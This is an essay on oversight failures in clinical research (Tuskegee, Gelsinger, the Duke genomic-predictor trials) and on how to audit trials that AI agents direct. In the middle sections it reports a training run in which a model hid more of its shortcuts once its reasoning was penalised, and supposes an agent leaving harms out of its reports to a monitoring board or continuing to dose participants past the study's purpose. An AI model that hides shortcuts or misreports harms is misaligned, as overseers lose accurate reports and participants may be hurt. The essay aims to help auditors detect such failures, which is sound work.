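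The calculation assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. In practice, a death will usually be on both, while a night in a distant hospital may be on neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than 15. Someone should first investigate the two events that the hospital recorded and the agent did not, to find out whether the agent never received the information, misunderstood it or omitted it.

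A separate route has two drawbacks. The statistician needs names or other identifiers to match the records, so the consent form has to mention this. Raw data also contain the errors that worry Chew and Hauke, so a person should check non-urgent discrepancies before the board acts on them. The statistician can use AI to help draft the closed report, but it should be a different model from the one running the study, and the totals should come straight from the data.

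Some harms don't appear in hospital records or laboratory results. To find them, a nurse who doesn't work for the sponsor could telephone ten randomly chosen participants before each board meeting, ask how they have been and whether they have reported any problems, and send her notes to the board without showing them to the agent.

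## Recognising oversight failures that recur

Evidence of harm protects participants only if somebody acts on it. In three notorious American cases, people who could have stopped the research repeatedly had good reason to do so but let it continue. The Duke University trials are the most relevant here because an algorithm was choosing patients' chemotherapy.

### Tuskegee, 1932 to 1972

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, without treating them. An official's letter that October described a study of six months or longer, but it went on for forty years. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) found no written protocol and no evidence that the men had given informed consent.

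Doctors already knew in 1932 that about 85% of patients treated at this late, symptomless stage did well, compared with 35% of untreated patients. But the drugs were toxic and treatment could take two years, so the panel accepted that a properly planned study of men who understood it might have been justified. By 1936 the investigators had reported that heart and nervous system disease was two to three times as common in the untreated men as in uninfected men, but they continued the study.

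In 1941 and 1942 the army rejected infected men, and the local draft board told some of them to start treatment at once. Health officials gave the board 256 names and asked it to leave those men off its treatment list, and the board agreed.

By the late 1940s doctors were recommending penicillin for this stage of syphilis, and by 1953 it was readily available. In 1950 a Public Health Service doctor named Wenger wrote that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives". He concluded that the service owed it to those who had died to make the study as good as possible.

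Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal infections for the service in San Francisco, protested to his superiors in the 1960s. In February 1969 the agency asked a committee of five outsiders whether to end the study. They met for just over three hours. Four agency employees and a fifth person who had helped run the study in the 1950s were there to inform them. The committee agreed that nobody would repeat such a study and that this one could still yield medical facts. It advised against treating men without signs of active disease, after hearing that a reaction to treatment might kill some of those with heart trouble. That risk was a reason to treat them cautiously and let them choose, but nobody appears to have asked them.

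In 1970 two officials recommended ending the Tuskegee syphilis study. The assistant chief of the responsible branch wrote that nothing learned would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", but the study continued. OnlineMedEd's *A Legacy of Bad Blood* recounts that Buxtun eventually took the story to Jean Heller of the Associated Press, who published it in July 1972. The government ended the study that November and authorised treatment for the men the following March, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*.

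### Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a partial form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which doctors used a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. Each group of participants received a higher dose than the last, and Gelsinger was in the highest-dose group. He died four days after the infusion.

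All four people in the fourth group had suffered severe (Grade III) adverse events. The team sent FDA a report, but then moved to the next dose without first talking to the agency and getting its verbal permission, as it had before every earlier increase. In a letter to James Wilson, who sponsored the trial and directed the gene therapy institute, FDA wrote that people considering joining the fifth group were therefore misled about the agency's part in the decision. An FDA official told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld, that the delays in reporting were protocol violations and "very serious".

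The protocol also set a limit of 70 micromoles for ammonia in the blood. The investigators enrolled one participant whose level was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. FDA blacked out the name in its letter, but newspapers reported at the time that Gelsinger had been over the limit. The investigators had revised parts of the protocol twice in 1998 without submitting the revisions, so FDA held them to the earlier version. Wilson conceded that the meaning of "less than" in another numerical limit should not have caused confusion.

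Wilson had founded Genovo, a company that stood to profit from the institute's discoveries, and both he and the university held shares in it. The people deciding whether a severe reaction warranted stopping the trial therefore worked at an institution that would gain if the method succeeded. This does not prove that money influenced any decision about a patient.

The researchers admitted some lapses but argued that none contributed to the death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Wilson's Explanation Rejected*. In 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, its partner in the trial, $514,622, to settle federal allegations of false statements and claims. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* reports that the university and its researchers admitted nothing and maintained that they had acted lawfully. The researchers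 may be right about the cause of death, since a participant with normal ammonia might also have died at that dose. But a pause after the fourth group would have given FDA a chance to prevent anyone from receiving that dose.

### The Duke trials, 2007 to 2010

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke announced a way to predict which chemotherapy would work against a patient's tumour. They compared laboratory cancer cells that a drug killed easily with cells that resisted it, identified the genes whose activity differed most, and used those genes to classify the tumour as sensitive or resistant. Duke opened two lung cancer trials in 2007 and a breast cancer trial in 2008 that used the predictions to guide treatment. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, counted 127 patients in these trials by July 2010 in its inquiry *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012).

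Colleagues of Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, wanted to use the method. The two statisticians began asking Duke about it in November 2006, seven months before the first patient enrolled, and could not reproduce the results. They reported this in a letter published in November 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust", and the breast cancer trial opened five months later.

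Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, traced the problems to mistakes that are easy to make in a spreadsheet. The Duke team had tested its predictor for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia samples, listing 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the samples listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. If the team had reversed the labels, an accurate predictor would recommend the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

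For cisplatin, a drug in the first lung trial, the published gene list was off by one row, so it named the gene next to each correct one. Four genes did not fit even after the statisticians allowed for this error, and two of the four were not on the chip used to measure the samples. The Duke paper had cited these four genes as evidence that the predictor made biological sense. For pemetrexed, used in the second lung trial, the team had the sensitive and resistant cells the wrong way round.

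Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, had meanwhile found problems there. In *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab*, Goldberg (2015) published Perez's memo and emails from March and April 2008. Perez wrote that the laboratory removed samples that didn't fit and presented the rest as confirmation. He asked for all analysis to stop until someone had independently checked the predictors, using data obtained "through channels that bypass the researchers".

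An associate dean, who described Nevins as a personal friend, advised Perez to take his concerns to Nevins. By Perez's account, Nevins recognised that he had a serious conflict of interest but still asked Perez not to send his letter to the foundation that paid for Perez's fellowship, because it would set off an internal investigation. Nevins promised to recheck every dataset himself. Perez agreed, and told the associate dean that a formal investigation was not necessary at that time. The university assured the foundation that nobody had alleged misconduct. Perez took his name off the laboratory's papers and repeated the year.

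Duke had the usual committees, but the one that judged the science apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers, and the ethics committee relied on the science committee. A genomics institute ran the trials instead of the cancer centre, which had far more experience with trials. The institute set up its own monitoring board, and one member had worked with the lead investigators on closely related research. The ethics committee also believed that a computer model was not a medical device and that the risk was low, because patients would get a standard drug whatever the model predicted. In 2009, FDA told the investigators that the tests had to go through its device process. The investigators changed the protocols and wrote back to ask whether this was still necessary. FDA has no record of receiving the letter, and the ethics committee took the lack of a reply to mean that no application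 was needed.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI) was stricter with the same laboratory. It had allowed another of the Duke predictors into a separate trial only if doctors did not use it to choose treatment. In 2009 its reviewers rejected a proposal to use six predictors in lung cancer patients. They noticed from the paperwork that Duke was already treating people this way, and contacted the university in September, the month the statisticians' paper appeared online.

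### A review without the main criticism

Duke suspended enrolment in October 2009 and told existing patients about the dispute. The ethics committee asked two outside statisticians whether the Duke team had answered its critics and whether the methods were valid. On November 9, while the statisticians were working, Baggerly sent Duke a new report. He had examined data that the laboratory had just posted and found that every sample used for validation was mislabelled. The university showed the report to Nevins, who asked that the statisticians not see it. Duke's leaders agreed, on the grounds that it might bias the review.

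In December the reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", but wrote that they could find no description of the methods detailed enough to repeat them. They also agreed with Nevins and Potti that no trial was using the pemetrexed predictor, although one had been using it since 2007. The Institute of Medicine thought that a deep enough review would probably have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and doubted that anyone had encouraged the reviewers to do one. Duke restarted all three trials early in 2010.

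NCI then discovered that it was paying for part of one trial, and believed this entitled it to ask for the data and code. Its statistician, Lisa McShane, could not reproduce the cisplatin results. In July 2010 the newsletter The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. That same month, 31 statisticians wrote to NCI in protest, and Duke suspended the trials for good, almost 28 months after Perez wrote his memo. When a Duke statistician finally compared the cisplatin data with the original measurements, the predictor no longer appeared to work.

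HHS concluded in its *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had altered data to make the predictors look accurate, including the outcomes of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset. He neither admitted nor denied this. The harm to patients is harder to establish. They received standard drugs, so using a worthless predictor would have been about as good as choosing between them at random, but using one built on reversed labels could have been worse.

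Several habits recur across these cases, and they leave traces an auditor can look for. Much of what follows about AI-directed studies is inference, because so few exist.

### When the goal outlives its reason

The Tuskegee panel identified six purposes that people had stated or implied for the study over the years, from planning a local syphilis programme to comparing the disease in Black and white patients. The procedures stayed much the same as the purposes changed. Eventually the study could hardly have served any of them, because about a quarter of the "untreated" men had received some treatment elsewhere by 1946, and the investigators had moved men from the comparison group into the infected group when they caught syphilis.

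An auditor can ask the person in charge of the study which result would still change how doctors treat patients, and compare the answer with the reason given in the original protocol. A study whose purpose has changed twice without a new review needs an explanation.

An AI agent could keep dosing participants after another trial has answered the study's question. If its task is to complete 26 weeks of dosing and the answer comes in week 10, the agent will continue unless someone has instructed it to take outside evidence into account. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have reported a case. The remedy is to set a date on which the study ends unless a named person renews it in writing.

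### When the overseers get their facts from the people they oversee

The 1969 committee heard from the agency whose study it was judging. The FDA relied on Wilson's team to report severe reactions. At Duke, the investigators gave the reviewers false information about which predictors were in use, and the reviewers repeated it in their report.

Honest overseers can fail this way without noticing, so asking them whether they feel independent is little use. An auditor can learn more by tracing one number from the board's last report, such as the count of serious adverse events, to the hospital record without the study team's help. If that is impossible, the board knows only what the team has told it. The auditor should also ask what critical material the institution received during a review and who decided whether the reviewers would see it.

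There is partial evidence for the AI form of this failure. Google described a Gemini training run in October 2026 in which a model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned after its written reasoning was accidentally penalised. That run was not part of a study of patients, so it is still an inference that an agent would omit harms from its reports to a monitoring board.

### When approval happens once

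At Duke, the approvals covered models that kept changing. The Institute of Medicine found that the team had not finalised its models before measuring how well they worked, so the reported accuracy did not apply to any single version. Wilson's team was using a protocol that FDA had never received. The Tuskegee study had no protocol, and the committee that finally reviewed it did so in a single afternoon, 37 years after the study began.

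A mismatch between what the committee approved and what is running today is a sign of an oversight failure. An auditor can compare the software version, entry criteria and planned number of participants, and read the annual renewals. If reviewers have asked no questions in three years, they may have stopped reading the renewals, though they may also have had nothing to ask.

A mild version of this failure occurred in Explore Science's third psychology study, which AI agents carried out with fewer than half the people its protocol called for. Nobody was at risk. A supplier changing a dosing model after the committee had approved the old one would be far more serious, but applying this to trials is still an inference.

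### When a warning goes to the person it is about

Buxtun and Perez both warned people who were responsible for the work. Duke had a compliance hotline and a policy of encouraging dissent. Its leaders told the Institute of Medicine that the problems had never reached the right people through those channels. Emails that Goldberg published show that the vice dean for research and the dean of the medical school corresponded about Potti in April 2008.

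A poster advertising a hotline is weak evidence that people will report concerns. An auditor could ask a nurse, a data manager and a student whom they would tell if they thought the study was hurting people, then check whether anyone they name gains from the study's success. The auditor could also read the log of concerns. In a long trial with hundreds of patients, an empty log suggests that people are keeping quiet or that nobody is writing anything down.

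In Oralytics, an algorithm-directed trial, engineers acted quickly when clinical staff noticed blank message schedules. This is encouraging, but it is the only relevant observation from such a trial. If AI agents replace those staff, there will likely be no insiders left to warn anyone. The protocol could give participants a direct line to the monitoring board and let the software raise alarms there too, provided the sponsor can't filter either channel.

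### When the work has another name

Studies can escape the usual oversight because of how they are described. Officials told the Tuskegee men that they had "bad blood". By the late 1960s, the federal health department required every institution that received its grants to protect research participants, while one of its own agencies continued the Tuskegee study. At Duke, the genomics institute worked with both stored samples and patients, so trials used to choose patients' chemotherapy bypassed the cancer centre. The Gelsinger trial does not fit this pattern, because everyone involved called it research.

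An auditor should look at what happens to the participants, because people can keep disputing what a project should be called. Random assignment, a comparison group, or a plan to publish or sell the result each suggests that the project is research, even if it is budgeted under another name. If a project has two of these and no ethics approval, someone should explain why it wasn't approved.

This kind of oversight failure is familiar in software, as in Facebook's experiment on users' moods, but not yet in AI-directed medicine. A health company whose AI agent varies customers' doses could call this personalisation, and might sincerely believe that it is.

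### How far the comparison holds

Officials in the Tuskegee syphilis study knew that the men were ill and that treatment existed, but over four decades they repeatedly chose not to offer it. The men were poor and Black, and the officials did not treat them as people entitled to decide. Better record-keeping would not have prevented this. An AI system has no such prejudice unless it learns one, and it has no career or shares to protect. But people at the company that builds it have both, and the company can reward the system for producing the results the company wants.

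An AI-directed trial could also go wrong without anyone acting dishonestly, which is a reason not to wait for proof of misconduct before intervening. Duke's leaders at first mistook the criticism for a dispute about obscure methods. The mistakes would have been just as dangerous if they had all been innocent, because a reversed label misdirects treatment whether or not someone reversed it on purpose.

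Two outsiders could work out what must have happened at Duke because most of the cell data were public and the laboratory had posted its software. They could not have done that for a trial directed by a commercial AI model whose weights and training data are secret. The sponsor of such a trial would have to give an independent statistician access to the weights and data before the trial, since it is unlikely to volunteer access during a scandal.

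Software could prevent some of the old failures. It could block an infusion for a participant whose ammonia level is 91 when the limit is 70, as reliably at the end of a night shift as at the start. It could report every severe reaction to the regulator within minutes. It could keep records in a standard form, which the Tuskegee investigators failed to do over five widely separated surveys, and check a dataset's labels against their source before anyone enrols. But it would enforce whichever protocol somebody had loaded, so if FDA had never seen that version, the software would consistently apply the wrong rules.

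The same error could occur at many sites at once, a danger with no close precedent. The Duke trials enrolled about four patients a month. If 40 hospitals installed the same faulty predictor and each enrolled five patients a month, together they would pass the Duke trials' total enrolment in under three weeks. The nearest historical parallel is a small trial that the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida opened in 2008. Its protocol cited the Duke method, and it had treated four patients when it closed in October 2009. Moffitt later said that it had developed its predictors itself.

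Using copies of one agent at every site also removes a safeguard that multi-site trials have had without planning for it. Hospitals make different mistakes, so if one site has three times as many falls as the others, a monitor knows where to look. When the same agent sets doses at all 40 hospitals, a bad setting increases falls at all of them at once, and no site stands out. Introducing each new version at two or three hospitals first would restore the comparison. A correction to central software can also reach every hospital the same day, if somebody has noticed the fault.

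### Whether scandals are a fair sample

Most research harms nobody, and a critic can fairly object that these cases are famous because they are unusual. Applying their lessons widely may burden thousands of decent studies with precautions against rare events. The Tuskegee panel anticipated this objection in its *Report on Charge III*, where it asked readers not to treat its proposals simply as a reaction to one objectionable project, but that request doesn't answer the objection.

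These cases show how oversight can fail while every committee is in place, but not how often it does. There is some evidence that the conditions are common. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 Nature Genetics papers, chosen without any suspicion of scandal. The results of ten were impossible to reproduce even in principle, although the journal required authors to deposit their raw data. Known scandals also undercount failures, since they include only those that somebody exposed. Goldberg thinks the Duke trials stopped for good only because Potti had lied about a scholarship. That may be too strong, given how hard NCI was already pressing, but it is troubling that the trials might otherwise have continued.

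Warning signs also appear in sound studies, which limits what an auditor should conclude from one. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 studies have a serious hidden failure, and that a given sign appears in nine of those ten and in 20% of the sound studies. The auditor will find the sign in 207 studies, of which 198 are sound. The sign is therefore far too weak to justify suspending a trial or accusing an investigator, but it does justify taking an afternoon to trace one number back to the hospital record.
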